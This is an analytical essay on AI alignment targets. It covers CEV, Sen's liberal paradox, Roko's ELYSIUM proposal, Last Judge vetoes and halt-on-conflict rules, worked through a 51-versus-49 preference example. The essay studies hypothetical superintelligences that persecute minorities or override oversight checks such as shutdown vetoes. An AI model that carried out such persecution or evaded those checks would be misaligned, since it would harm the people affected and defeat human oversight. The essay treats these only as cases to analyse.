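Cederborg argues that an AI that does what this group wants must change Dave, but an AI that gives each person meaningful influence over preferences about them must leave him alone. No AI can do both. If Cederborg is right, every version of CEV and every Condorcet AI fails his condition.

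The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises depend on what "influence" and "what the group wants" mean. Suppose the AI counted Dave's wishes about himself 50 times in a population of 100. He would have far more influence than anyone else, but he would still lose by 99 to 50 if the other 99 people disagreed with him. The AI is guaranteed to leave him alone only if his influence amounts to a veto over other people's wishes about him. Such a veto need not halt the AI, which could ignore those wishes and carry on with everything else.

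Some aggregation rules would also leave Dave alone. A unanimity rule would, because he objects. Nash bargaining over this one matter would too, if the AI did nothing when people failed to agree, because any change would make Dave worse off than if it did nothing. One could call these rules ways of finding out what a group wants, but Cederborg would not, because everyone in his example already agrees about what the group wants. His proof therefore shows that a rule cannot both let 99 people always overrule one person and give that person a veto. This is nearly true by definition, but it does show that no better reading of the group's will would protect Dave.

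Cederborg thinks people expect otherwise because they imagine the group as a being that would object if the AI hurt its members. He compares this mistake to expecting that whatever Gregg wants must be good for Gregg's cells. Gregg might want the AI to copy his mind into a computer and let every cell in his body die, and their deaths would not show that the AI had misunderstood him.

The comparison overstates the gap between a group and its members. Gregg's cells have no wishes for an AI to consult, whereas an aggregation rule starts from the members' own wishes. For instance, if the AI adds up everyone's utilities, it will never choose an option when another would be better for everyone. But that guarantee doesn't protect Dave, because changing him suits the other 99.

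The well-being exception may also leave Dave unprotected. If the others wanted to change him because they thought he would be happier, their wishes would count without his approval. To protect him, the rule would have to give Dave's own view of his well-being priority over theirs.

### A group that wants to protect its members

Unlike the people in the example, real people care about autonomy. If most of the 99 thought Dave should decide what happens to his own hands, an AI that followed the group would leave him alone. People might also want each household or country to live by its own values within its borders.

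Cederborg answers that two designs can act alike without being the same. If everybody cared only about cheesecake, an AI that followed the group would make as much cheesecake as possible, and so would an AI built only to make cheesecake. The two would act differently as soon as people wanted something else. Similarly, a group that values autonomy protects Dave only as long as it values autonomy more than it dislikes the noise.

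Fully informed members of a solid majority would know that they did not need minority rights for their own safety. The 51 could vote for a bill of rights that covered only themselves, and the 49 would then have to rely on the 51 believing that everyone deserves the same protection. Many people believe this, and longer reflection might persuade more, but a majority that believes it is unlikely to persecute anyone even without a bill of rights.

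### Sen's liberal paradox

Protected decisions can conflict with unanimous preferences as well as with majority ones. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from the common complaint that majority rule is illiberal. Sen says you should be free to choose the colour of your own walls, and whether to sleep on your back or your belly, even if most of the community wants you to choose differently.

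Sen requires only that at least two people each get to settle one choice between two options. He shows that even this small amount of liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle, which requires society to prefer one option to another if everybody does.

His example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their preferences as follows.

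| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Prude should decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, and he prefers that nobody read it. Lewd should decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it, and he prefers to read it. Society should therefore rank Lewd reading above nobody reading, and nobody reading above Prude reading. But both would rather Prude read the book than Lewd read it, so the result is a cycle, as Econlib explains. Whichever outcome an AI chose, it would override either one person's protected choice or a preference they share.

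*The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* identifies three requirements that no procedure can meet together: accepting every possible combination of preferences, respecting freedom and following unanimous preferences. Designers who want to respect freedom through protected spheres must therefore give up one of the other two.

They might hope to give up the requirement to accept every combination of preferences. The conflict would disappear if Lewd and Prude stopped caring what the other read, as they might after extrapolation. The same paper finds a similar paradox in Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, on which people are unfree if they live at somebody else's mercy, however kindly that person treats them. It argues that restricting the permitted preferences does not easily resolve the paradox for republicans. On Pettit's account, the 49 would be unfree even if the majority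 chose to protect them, as long as it could withdraw that protection at will.

Cederborg claims that his own condition creates no contradictions, because it determines which preferences the AI adopts without guaranteeing anyone a particular outcome. His claim holds in Sen's example. Lewd's wish for Prude to read the book is about Prude, and Prude's wish to keep it from Lewd is about Lewd. If neither approves of the other's wish, the AI ignores both. Lewd still wants to read the book and Prude still does not want to, so Lewd reads it. The condition avoids the cycle in Sen's paradox by giving up unanimity, since both of them would have preferred Prude to read the book.

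The approval exception can restore unanimity. Lewd and Prude could each agree to let the other's wish count, in a deal where Prude reads the book and Lewd does not. The AI would then have to enforce the deal, because afterwards Prude would rather throw the book away. Letting people sign away protected choices helps when both sides gain, but it also gives others a reason to pressure them to sign.

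Mapping Ignorance describes a later result by the philosopher Hun Chung, who proved that the conflict can remain even if a theory of rights allows for the different ways people describe the same events. Some people had hoped that this allowance might soften the paradox. Differences in description are also a problem for Cederborg's filter. Someone who objects to pink walls may say he wants an attractive street, while the owner says she wants to control her house. The AI must decide which description to use before it can tell whose approval it needs.

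### Starting with the group or the individual

In 2004, Yudkowsky considered building CEV on each person's own volition to avoid a "tyranny of the extrapolated majority". He thought individual rule might make sense as a final arrangement, but he objected to starting with it.

Individual rule needs common rules about who counts as an individual and what happens when one person's choices affect another. The programmers would have to write these rules, and no individual could later rewrite them for everybody, so any mistakes would be permanent. A group could start with collective decisions and adopt individual rule later, but it could not switch from individual rule to collective decisions. Yudkowsky calls this a "one-way hatch" and says that if only the reverse switch were possible, he would start with individual rule.

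Yudkowsky rejects a built-in bill of rights for similar reasons. An AI can learn what people consider an inalienable right only by asking them, and he would expect to get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten himself. When a questioner said that a minority's rights should give it power only over its own members, he replied that this would already build individual rule into the design. He guesses that humanity's extrapolated volition would choose a bill of rights for the AI's successor, and might make it binding on every later system.

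Yudkowsky's other argument concerns people who cannot look after their own interests. An infant does not yet want to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only what was in the infant's mind might produce a vastly more capable infant instead of a grown person. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might not want what others would regard as rescue. He suggests that humanity might require a six-year-old to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding how to develop further. But he is unsure whether a later civilisation would approve, and leaves the question to humanity's extrapolated volition.

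These are good reasons to let others make some decisions for a person, but they do not show that a majority will make the right ones. Starting with the group allows a later switch to individual rule, but a majority that wants to persecute the 49 has no reason to make that switch. It could also prevent the switch permanently by excluding them from future votes. Both ways of starting therefore risk a permanent mistake.

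The comparison between the two risks depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the programmers would make a lasting error in the rules that give each person control over their own life, and a 5% chance that the extrapolated majority would be hostile. Starting with individual rule is then better only if a hostile majority would do more than ten times as much harm as the error. That is quite possible, since a badly drawn boundary between two people's lives might be a lasting nuisance, while a superintelligence could make persecution worse than anything in history.

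Yudkowsky's remaining safeguard is a "Last Judge", someone who looks at the expected outcome and can call off the launch. The 49 would then depend on that person's judgement.

Cederborg's filter falls between the two ways of starting. The group can still redesign almost everything, including the AI itself, but nobody can vote for a new design in order to hurt Steve. The well-being exception allows parents to want things for their infants. However, the programmers would have to define "well-being" and "about Steve", and if the filter could never change, their errors would be permanent, as Yudkowsky feared.

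An exception broad enough to help infants may also let everybody else change Dave. Designers could limit it to people who cannot decide for themselves, but then somebody has to judge who qualifies, and a hostile majority could declare the 49 incompetent. A woman with dementia who once valued her independence above everything may now be content to let others run her life, and the AI must decide whether her earlier or her present self has the right to approve what is done to her.

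### Dividing space and resources

Another way to give people control over their own lives is to separate them. In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko (2024) suggests giving everyone a personal utopia, designed by an AI advocate that represents their extrapolated wishes. Common rules would forbid unwanted torture and using one utopia as a weapon against another. A commenter on the proposal suggests that a superintelligence could simply impose equal shares of computing power, since people would prefer virtual worlds to physical ones.

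Division works well when people mainly care about their own surroundings. Suppose the options in the running example are ways of organising daily life, and A harms the 49 only because they would have to live under it. The 51 could then have A in their territory, and the 49 could have C in theirs. Everyone would get 10 points, for a total of 1,000, compared with 851 under B.

Roko thinks most conflicts could become negotiations over who gets how much. He points out that people who live far apart seldom commit crimes against each other or carry on vendettas. But he expects people to haggle over what rights they have in other people's utopias, and admits he has no fully satisfactory solution.

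Cederborg replied in the comments with a case in which nobody breaks the rules. Bob wishes nobody harm, but he cares greatly that an ethical AI build his utopia, and he believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's advocate creates a mind called OldSteve, a person Steve could have become. OldSteve believes he has a duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically to being created. He then suffers terribly for reasons internal to his mind, without anyone torturing him. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself and would be horrified.

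Roko proposes keeping Bob's advocate from knowing that Steve exists. He asks how Bob, with no memory of Steve, could want to create OldSteve. This might work against someone with a particular victim in mind, but secrecy doesn't help people who care about how everyone lives. If someone wants slavery abolished everywhere, hiding slaves from that person doesn't fulfill the wish, because the slaves are still not free.

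Roko also suggests letting anyone block a computation they object to in another utopia by giving up as many resources as it uses. Both sides' resources would be destroyed, which is meant to encourage negotiation. Cederborg objects that this loss would not deter people with simple needs. If everyone starts with one unit of resources, ten such people could destroy everything that nine others own by giving up nine of their own ten units. Each of the ten would keep a tenth of a unit, which might be plenty for a long and pleasant life. In the running example, the 51 could destroy everything the 49 own and still have two units to share. They could also threaten to do so to control how the 49 live.

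Borders give even less protection to those born or created inside them. A child brought up in a strict religious territory might want to leave, but she could do so only if she knew about other places and had somewhere to go. Guaranteeing both requires an authority that can act inside every territory, and some communities would see its visits as the interference that the division was supposed to end.

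Roko gives the example of a man who fills a volcano lair with companions created to enjoy living there. Their lives might be good, but a different world might suit them better. Banning their creation would deprive the man of his companions and prevent lives they would have enjoyed. Roko suggests requiring informed consent and checking how much of a created being's life is miserable. But consent is weak evidence here, because whoever designs a mind can also design what it will consent to, as Bob's advocate did with OldSteve.

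Cederborg's rule, as he states it, covers only the people whose preferences the AI starts from, so created minds would have no say over what others wanted for them. Yampolskiy (2019) notes that some people have proposed also counting the interests of future people, potential people and other sentient beings. But counting new minds in a division of resources would reward whoever created the most. If each of the 49 made one like-minded companion and everybody received an equal share, their side would hold 98 shares to the majority's 51. If new minds received no share, they would depend on their creators for the computing power that kept them alive.

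## Ways an AI could halt when preferences conflict

When people disagree, a halt rule makes the AI stop, either completely or only on the disputed matter. Under all the rules considered so far, the AI usually acts despite disagreement. Designers of a halt rule must choose its trigger, the exact condition that counts as a conflict, and decide who can set it off and what happens after the AI stops.

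### Stopping when people's wishes are unclear

In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to stop when it cannot tell what people want. He calls unpredictable wishes "spread" and self-contradictory wishes "muddle", and both add to what he calls "chaos". When there is too much chaos, the AI should not guess, but can leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. If humanity's wishes as a whole are too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the attempt to fail "visibly and safely".

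This trigger misses many conflicts, because people can disagree clearly. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people, once extrapolated, would agree with some proposition. He thinks a prediction like that might be good enough to act on, even though it means that about one person in five would not agree. In the running example, everyone's wishes are consistent and the extrapolation is perfect, so the AI would find no chaos and would carry on, even in the severe case.

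The essay also provides for an orderly shutdown if people's extrapolated volitions reject being acted on. An AI that had learned to predict people well might predict that they would not want a machine without a soul to predict them. It would then replace itself with something people preferred or, failing that, shut down. Yudkowsky sees this provision as part of the idea itself, since an AI that does what people want has to stop if they want it to. But a minority cannot use it alone, because people's volitions must agree on stopping. The 49 could not use it to avoid option A, because the 51 prefer A to halting.

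Disagreement can also end the attempt directly. If the AI's limited search for a question that humanity can answer finds no coherence, Yudkowsky would have it fail, on the grounds that humanity apparently doesn't want anything. He calls forcing a confident answer "a huge no-no". This is the closest he comes to a rule for halting when preferences conflict, but he gives no figure for how much agreement is enough. The rule probably wouldn't stop the AI in the running example, where all 100 people prefer both B and C to halting.

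### One person with an off switch

The Last Judge is a human check on the finished design. Before the launch, one person, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, looks at the future the AI is expected to bring about and decides whether to proceed or stop, but cannot ask for changes. Yudkowsky thinks that programmers who adjusted the outcome would be taking over the world, whereas anyone may refuse to take part in a project.

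If the result is 0, the AI never starts. The programmers could then use another of the three or so attempts that Yudkowsky allows them, starting from a different group of minds, such as an idealised generic person with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. Arbital's entry warns against allowing a dozen attempts, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

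A judge might also reject a good future. Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was wise if it led to that. He thinks something about humanity's future is guaranteed to horrify people today, however well things go. In one of his examples, extrapolated humanity decides to give infants private universes. The judge sees weeping parents, reads sophisticated philosophical justifications and has to decide whether this is a reason to shut down the AI.

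Not looking at the result is dangerous too. In an Arbital thought experiment, ancient Greeks build a CEV and look at the result. They are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle and are tempted to override it. If they refuse to look in order to avoid that temptation, they might miss a design mistake that turns the world into paperclips.

The entry's compromise is to tell the programmers nothing beyond the judge's 0. To guarantee this, the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off after a 0, so that the programmers could not use the judge's reaction to steer their next attempt. But a judge who will die after a veto has a strong reason to approve a future that is merely bad. Looking at the predicted future is also a risk, because it might contain things that damage or manipulate the mind of anyone who sees them.

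The Last Judge halts the AI over a conflict only if the judge cares about that conflict. Suppose that in the severe case, the AI plans to carry out A, and the designers pick a judge at random from the 100 people. If judges think only of their own group, there is a 51% chance that the judge will approve the persecution. With three such judges, each holding a veto, the chance that all of them come from the majority falls to about 13%. But extra judges also block more good futures. If each has a 10% chance of vetoing a good future, three judges would block it 27% of the time and twelve would block it 72% of the time.

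*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* discusses a version in which an extrapolated person holds the veto. Such a judge might be harder to shock, but ordinary designers would have to define the extrapolation, and if they got it wrong, the judge might be useless. Designers can also add a judge to almost any project, so having one does not help them decide what the AI should aim at. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that deciding on the aim is urgent with or without a judge. If a project's goal has a 50% chance of being disastrous and a judge would catch nine disasters in ten, the remaining risk is 5%. Better analysis that cut the chance of a disastrous goal to 10% would lower the remaining risk to 1%.

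### A veto for the people behind the project

Yudkowsky later outlined a more elaborate check for a population whose values would appall the project's backers. In Arbital's version of the problem, even after extrapolation, 90% of people would accept a world where it was legal to own artificial people as slaves, as long as they were among the owners. They would gain so much from absolute power over their creations that they would prevail over a strongly opposed minority, even in a moral parliament.

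He argues that the usual reasons for giving everyone a say fail here. Fairness to the 90% conflicts with fairness to the slaves. By the backers' own standards, the 90% are not wiser than they are. Nor would the backers be betraying the 90%, who by assumption neither supported the project nor had to permit it. He proposes the following procedure:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth and works out what they would have it do.
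2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. Their joint volition approves or rejects the plan but cannot amend it. If it approves, the AI goes ahead.
3. If it rejects the plan, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it discards whatever parts of people would ignore others' wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power.
4. The contributors' volition judges the new plan. If it rejects that too, the AI shuts down safely, and people rethink the project or turn to a fallback that they have agreed on.

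The AI also has to remove some considerations from people's extrapolated minds. In the first step, those minds must not worry that somebody will check the plan, because that worry could change the plan. When the contributors judge it, they must not consider what would follow a rejection. Otherwise they might reject an acceptable plan worth 60 to them in the hope of a fallback worth 90, when the procedure is meant to test only whether the plan is too horrible to allow.

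The contributors thus have a veto that no one else on Earth has. Yudkowsky defends the third step as poetic justice, because anyone who objects to losing the part of themselves that would disregard others is asking for consideration that this part would never give. He also rejects the claim that fairness requires running the second plan even if the contributors would hate it. "Our own power may not be used against us," he writes, so people who would regret having built a machine have no duty to switch it on.

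That argument supports the final shutdown better than it supports the earlier steps. Refusing to run the AI leaves other people without something they had no right to demand. But when the contributors reject the first plan, the AI moves on to one that gives some people's wishes less weight, so the veto also influences the outcome a little.

The contributors may also disagree among themselves. The AI needs an aggregation rule to find their joint volition, so a conflict like the one between the 51 and the 49 could reappear within a much smaller group. The outcome also depends heavily on who the contributors are. Suppose the first step produces option A in the severe case. If all the contributors belong to the 51, they may well approve it without anyone asking the 49. If they belong to the 49, they reject it, and the AI filters out the wish to persecute before it tries again. Artificial people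 who do not yet exist contribute nothing, so they depend entirely on whether the contributors care about them.

A shutdown returns the decision to people who may be in a hurry. In the comments on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg imagines that launching a sovereign AI requires approval from the United Nations Security Council, where each of five permanent members has a veto. The current governments agree on a design but want to study it further. If a new political movement took over one of the five, it could block the launch, perhaps permanently, so the governments have a reason to launch before they have found the design's flaws. If each of the five had an independent 10% chance of being taken over during the study, there would be a 41% chance that at least one was.

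### Staying out of disputed matters

The AI could halt on only some matters. Under Arbital's outline, it would ignore those on which people's wishes don't cohere, such as pizza toppings, and act on the rest. A group with strong enough objections could keep the AI out of one matter without stopping its other work.

Suppose that in the severe case, option A combines a cure for a disease with persecution. The cure is worth 9 points to each of the 100 people. The persecution gives 1 point to each of the 51 people in the majority and takes 109 points from each of the 49 in the minority, which produces the original totals of +10 and −100. An AI that halted completely would leave everyone at 0, while an AI that only stayed out of the persecution could still provide the cure and give everyone 9 points.

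Arbital defends this selective approach with the example of helping a person who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these choices, but a friend could still offer all three toppings at once and see which one the person takes, or let the person choose and make sure the pizza isn't poisoned. Refusing to deal with the person at all would be less helpful. Similarly, people who disagree about toppings can still agree that starving people should eat.

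The entry therefore treats disagreement about everything as a sign that the designers have probably chosen a silly way of working out what people want and should reconsider it. An example is an AI that finds no sense in which most people want to avoid being turned into paperclips. On this view, a complete halt looks more like a design fault than evidence that humanity wants nothing coherent, a possibility Yudkowsky was more willing to accept in 2004.

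Selective abstention works best when issues are separate, but people's preferences often link them. Suppose 60 people want much longer lives only if births are limited, and the other 40 want them only if births are not limited. Everyone likes the idea of longer lives, but they disagree about births, so the AI does nothing about births. If births then remain unlimited, the 60 no longer want longer lives, so the AI cannot simply leave out the disputed issue and carry out the rest.

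Pizza is also an easy case because each person can have a different topping. An AI that stays out of a dispute over whether anyone may keep slaves leaves the answer to whoever has the power to impose one. One participant in an online discussion of CEV said they would be content with an AI that prevented human extinction and did nothing else until everyone agreed. Another replied that, on a narrow reading of this proposal, the AI would not stop half of humanity from murdering the other half. Even preventing extinction might not have everyone's support, since some people believe the world must end and want to hasten it.

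### Producing nothing while conflict remains

A stricter proposal is that CEV should output nothing if irreconcilable conflicts remain after extrapolation, instead of siding with the majority. A commenter suggested this in reply to a critic who said that CEV would let a majority impose its values on everyone else. The critic answered that CEV would then never output anything, and thought there was no value that everyone in the world would share. For example, the critic valued the lives of certain friends, while many other people valued the deaths of people like those friends, and better information might not change this.

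The commenter, who did not believe in moral truths that everyone could discover, largely accepted the point. To rescue the proposal by leaving out psychopaths, designers would need a moral standard for deciding who is too immoral to count, and CEV was supposed to provide that standard.

The critic's reply is decisive only if one dissenter is enough to trigger a halt. Agreement in Yudkowsky's sense comes in degrees, so one psychopath among billions would hardly reduce it. Much also depends on whether the AI halts entirely or only on the disputed matter. An AI that stayed out of only the dispute over the critic's friends would not kill them and could still cure diseases for everyone.

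Designers who want to avoid both extremes have to say how much agreement the AI needs before it acts. If they require too much, a few people who think death is good for us could block a cure for ageing, and if they require too little, 99% of people could agree to kill the other 1% for fun. Designers cannot leave this choice to humanity's extrapolated volition at the outset, because the AI needs a standard of agreement before it can work out what that volition is. A later version could change the standard, but the change would first have to meet the original one.

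### Acting only when nobody loses

One proposed repair to the moral parliament would let delegates vote only for Pareto improvements, while still imagining that a random draw decides the outcome. People who want to hurt others would lose their bargaining power, because delegates could not vote for a hell that made its inhabitants worse off. The repair would also work as a halt rule, with the AI stopping whenever no option was permitted.

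In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that among billions of people, every action, including inaction, makes things worse for someone. He concludes that the proposal is incoherent because it forbids everything the AI could do. If he is right, the list of permitted actions would always be empty.

In online discussion, he supported his claim with the example of a man who believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics. The man would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty, and no gift will change his mind. The AI cannot satisfy both sides, however many options it has, because punishing heretics makes them worse off and sparing them makes things worse by the man's standards.

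Cederborg's whole claim is true if the baseline is a world in which nobody builds the AI. Compared with that world, even an idle AI is a loss to this man, because a powerful machine now exists and, in his view, is failing in its duty. If the baseline is instead a world in which the AI exists but does nothing, inaction cannot make anyone worse off. The list of improvements might still be empty, because another believer might think that an AI that never acts is not in charge of anything, and so prefer permanent inaction to any action that spares heretics. But the rule would be coherent, because the AI could remain idle.

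The argument also depends on a broad meaning of "worse off". The man's own life might be longer and more comfortable with the AI than without it, and he counts as worse off only because he cares about what happens to other people. If designers counted only gains and losses within each person's own life, his objection would no longer remove every option from the list. Cederborg argues that ignoring only the man's wish to see heretics suffer would not solve the problem, because he also objects to an unethical AI deciding humanity's fate.

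Hostility alone does not rule out Pareto improvements either. They run out only when nothing can make up for someone's loss. Suppose the AI can hand out 20 cakes to nine heretics and one fanatic. Each heretic gains 1 point for every cake they receive. The fanatic gains 1 point for every cake he receives and loses 1 for every cake a heretic receives. If he gets 11 cakes and each heretic gets one, he is 2 points better off and each heretic is 1 point better off. The division is unfair, because his hostility gets him ten more cakes than anyone else, but nobody is worse off.

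Extrapolation might remove many uncompromising objections, since people who learn their religion is mistaken may stop caring about heresy. Cederborg replies that everyone with such an objection would have to change, because one person who insists on punishing another and one who refuses to be punished are enough to block every option.

### How vetoes add up

Even very rare objections become likely in a population of billions. Suppose that each of eight billion people independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting to a plan. On average, eight people will object, and the chance that nobody does is

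(1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^8,000,000,000 ≈ e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.03%.

For an even chance of no objection, each person's chance of objecting would have to be about one in 11.5 billion.

The result depends on people's objections being independent. Suppose instead that humanity consists of 8,000 blocs of a million people, everyone in a bloc always thinks alike, and each bloc has a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting. The chance of no objection is then above 99.999%. Real people fall somewhere between these two cases. Shared cultures and information make their views more alike, but a large population also contains people with very unusual minds, any one of whom can use a veto.

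Considering more plans helps if people object to different ones. If each plan has a 0.03% chance of being opposed by nobody, an AI that looked at 3,000 unrelated plans would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one that nobody opposed. A superintelligence could examine far more. But a longer list doesn't help if the same person objects to everything on it, like the man who would rather have no AI than one that spares heretics.

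Designers could let the AI proceed despite a few objections. If they set the limit at one person in a million, more than 8,000 people would have to object to stop a plan, so the eight objectors expected in the example would not stop it. The limit would also let the AI do anything to a group of 8,000 people, as long as nobody else objected.

### Triggers for the 51 and the 49

In the running example, different triggers lead to different results from the same preferences.

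| Trigger for a complete halt | Severe case | Mild case |
|---|---|---|
| First choices differ | Halt | Halt |
| The majority's favourite makes someone worse off than halting | Halt | Halt |
| The majority's favourite costs someone more than 50 points | Halt | A |
| No option is better than halting for everyone | B or C | B or C |

If the AI halts whenever first choices differ, it never considers B. The 51 want A and the 49 want C, so it halts and everyone gets 0. Under B, each of the 51 would have gained 9 points and each of the 49 would have gained 8. With this trigger, the AI treats a dispute about which good thing to do the same way as a dispute about whether to persecute someone. It would halt even if 99 people ranked B first and one person ranked it a close second.

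Halting because the majority's favourite makes someone worse off targets harm more directly, but it also keeps the AI from reaching B, because the AI stops once it finds that A is bad for the 49 and doesn't look for another option. Allowing losses of up to 50 points lets the AI distinguish persecution from a nuisance, provided that it can measure how much people lose. It then carries out A in the mild case, for a total gain of 461 points.

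If the AI halts only when no option would leave everyone better off than halting would, it rules out A but needs a second rule to choose between B and C. In this case, a bare majority, adding up everyone's points and Nash bargaining would all lead to B. So would choosing the option that is best for the worst-off person, because everyone gets at least 8 points under B, while each of the 51 gets only 2 under C. Following one randomly chosen person would give C a 49% chance. If the second rule were to halt whenever first choices differ, the AI would halt after all, because the 51 prefer B and the 49 prefer C.

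A single dissenter can also be enough to set off this trigger. Suppose that one of the 49 dislikes being governed by an AI and would lose 1 point even under B or C. Then no option is better for everyone than halting, so the AI halts, and the other 99 people miss out on the 8 or 9 points they would have gained from B.

The designers could ignore losses of 5 points or less, which would allow B and C again. This rule would still exclude A in the severe case, but it would allow A in the mild case, where each of the 49 loses only 1 point under A. If a bare majority then made the final choice, the AI would carry out A, even though B has a higher total.

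## Whether halting on conflict is ever worse than majority rule

A halt rule can stop an AI from doing good as well as harm. Still, there is a simple argument that halting on conflict is never worse than majority rule. When groups agree, the AI does what they all want under either rule. When they conflict, majority rule benefits the winners at the losers' expense, and halting spares the losers. Halting would then dominate majority rule, meaning it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one.

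The argument resembles the suggestion in online discussions of CEV that an AI should output nothing instead of siding with the majority when conflicts remain after extrapolation. Nobody seems to have published it as a formal claim about dominance, so the version below is a reconstruction. It needs a measure of how well a rule does and an exact trigger for halting, both of which the informal argument leaves out.

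### A version that can be proved

Suppose we measure each group's gain or loss under a rule compared with halting, and score the rule by the worst result. Halting always scores 0, because it is the baseline.

Suppose also that the AI first works out what the majority would choose. If that choice would leave anyone worse off than halting would, the AI halts. Otherwise it does what the majority wants.

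Let s be the score of the majority's choice. Majority rule always scores s. If s is negative, the AI halts under the halt rule and scores 0. If s is zero or more, the AI carries out the majority's choice and also scores s. The halt rule's score is therefore the larger of the two numbers:

halt rule's score = max(s, 0)

This is never lower than s, and it is higher whenever the majority's choice makes somebody worse off, so the halt rule dominates majority rule on this measure.

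The result depends on what triggers a halt. The table compares the trigger used in the proof with one that halts the AI whenever the groups' first choices differ.

| Options available | Majority's choice | Majority rule's score | Halt if anyone would be worse off | Halt if first choices differ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All four, severe case | A | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| All four, mild case | A | −1 | 0 | 0 |
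| B, C and halting | B | +8 | +8 | 0 |
| B and halting | B | +8 | +8 | +8 |

When A is unavailable, the 51 want B and the 49 want C. Majority rule selects B, which gives each of the 49 their second choice and a gain of 8. If the AI halts because first choices differ, each of the 49 misses out on that gain, and each of the 51 misses out on a gain of 9. The same would happen with A available if B were the larger group's favourite. The informal argument leaves out such cases because it rests on the assumption that whoever loses a vote is also harmed by the result.

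With the right trigger for halting, the AI only has to know whether anybody ranks the majority's choice below halting, which a ballot could show. It doesn't have to measure anyone's loss or compare losses between people on a common scale.

### Why the proof is weaker than it looks

The proof also works for other rules and other measures, because being able to halt can't make an AI do worse if it halts exactly when halting scores higher. For example, an AI that obeyed a dictator, but halted whenever the dictator's choice would leave someone worse off, would dominate an AI that always obeyed the dictator. Similarly, if the AI halted whenever the majority's choice would produce less total welfare than halting, the halt rule would dominate majority rule on total welfare.

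The halt rule isn't the best rule even on the measure used in the proof. Suppose that instead of halting when it finds that A is bad for the 49, the AI rules out every option that would leave anyone worse off than halting, then follows the majority on what remains. If the majority's original choice was harmless, it still wins. If it was harmful, the AI picks an option that is at least as good as halting for everyone, which is B in the running example. This rule also needs only rankings, and it dominates the simple halt rule for every person, on total welfare and on the measure in the proof.

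The proof still holds if we consider individuals instead of groups, but the AI halts much more easily. Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that anything an AI does will make somebody worse off. If that is true when halting is the baseline, the AI will always halt. An AI that never did anything would then also dominate majority rule, since it would always score 0 and the majority's choice would always score less. This happens because the measure depends only on the largest loss. Halting would score higher than a plan that took one point from one person and gave everyone else a thousand.

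### Total welfare and each group's interests

The halt rule from the proof gives higher total welfare than majority rule in the severe version of the running example, where A's total is −4,390, but lower total welfare in the mild version, where A's total is +461. If A takes L points from each of the 49, its total is 510 − 49L, which is positive when L is below about 10.4.

If the AI halts only when the majority's choice has a lower total than halting, the halt rule never does worse than majority rule on total welfare or on the largest loss, and it sometimes does better on both. A total below zero means that at least one group loses, so halting raises the total and prevents the largest loss. Otherwise the AI does what the majority wants, and the two rules have the same result. But this trigger requires the AI to compare gains and losses between people, and it doesn't protect the 49 in the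 mild case, where each of them loses a point. Halting in that case would lower the total by 461 points.

The two groups also have opposite interests. Majority rule dominates for the larger group, because a solid majority always gets its favourite option under majority rule but sometimes loses it under the halt rule. The halt rule dominates for the smaller group, because it replaces every loss with 0 and changes nothing else. The larger group never triggers a halt itself, since it cannot rank its own favourite below halting.

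In the severe case, halting denies each of the 51 people a gain of 10 points to spare each of the 49 a loss of 100. Many people would not count those missing 10 points as a real loss if they came from enjoying persecution. But the gains in the mild case might be ordinary. If A is a power station whose hum slightly annoys the 49, halting would deprive the 51 of cheap electricity because of a noise, and it is hard to see why that loss should not count.

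When there are more than two groups, halting can hurt some of the people who lost the vote. Suppose the majority's plan would give 51 people 10 points each, give 5 points each to 29 people who voted for something else, and take 1 point each from the other 20. If the AI halts, the 29 miss out on 5 points each so that the 20 avoid losing 1 each.

### What people lose when an AI stands by

Halting counts as 0 in all these scores, but that doesn't make it neutral. In one online discussion of CEV, a participant argued that there is no such thing as doing nothing, because an AI that does nothing favours your friends if they can defend themselves, but favours whoever wants them dead if they are a powerless minority.

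A critic in another discussion imagined 80% of humanity forming a coalition to kill the other 20% and take their resources. There would be no near-consensus to stop the killing, so an AI that acted only on consensus would not intervene. A defender of such an AI replied that extrapolated people would not kill for resources when everyone had plenty. The critic answered that people might always want more computing power, because they could use it to live longer in a simulation.

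The defender also said that if extrapolated people really wanted to kill each other, it would be better for the AI to stay out than to impose one side's values on the other. This may be a reasonable view of what the AI's designers are responsible for, since building a machine that carries out a massacre is different from building one that stays idle. But staying out would not protect the victims, and a rule meant to spare the losers should be judged partly by what happens to them.

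Another participant pointed out that humanity already has fairly effective ways of preventing mass killing. An AI that did not help with this might still be useful for other things. The critic replied that massacres still happen and would become the leading cause of death if the AI cured disease and ageing.

In the severe case, the 49 might still prefer halting even if they expected the 51 to persecute them by ordinary means once the AI halted. Suppose each of the 49 would lose 30 points from that persecution. That is less than the 100 they would lose if a superintelligence persecuted them. In the mild case, they would prefer A if the AI kept the peace while carrying it out, because each would lose 1 point under A and 30 if the AI halted.

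Designers could have the AI prevent violence but otherwise do nothing. They would then have to decide what counts as violence and whom the AI should protect, and the two groups might disagree about both. The AI would also overrule a majority that wanted to use force, so it would not have fully halted.

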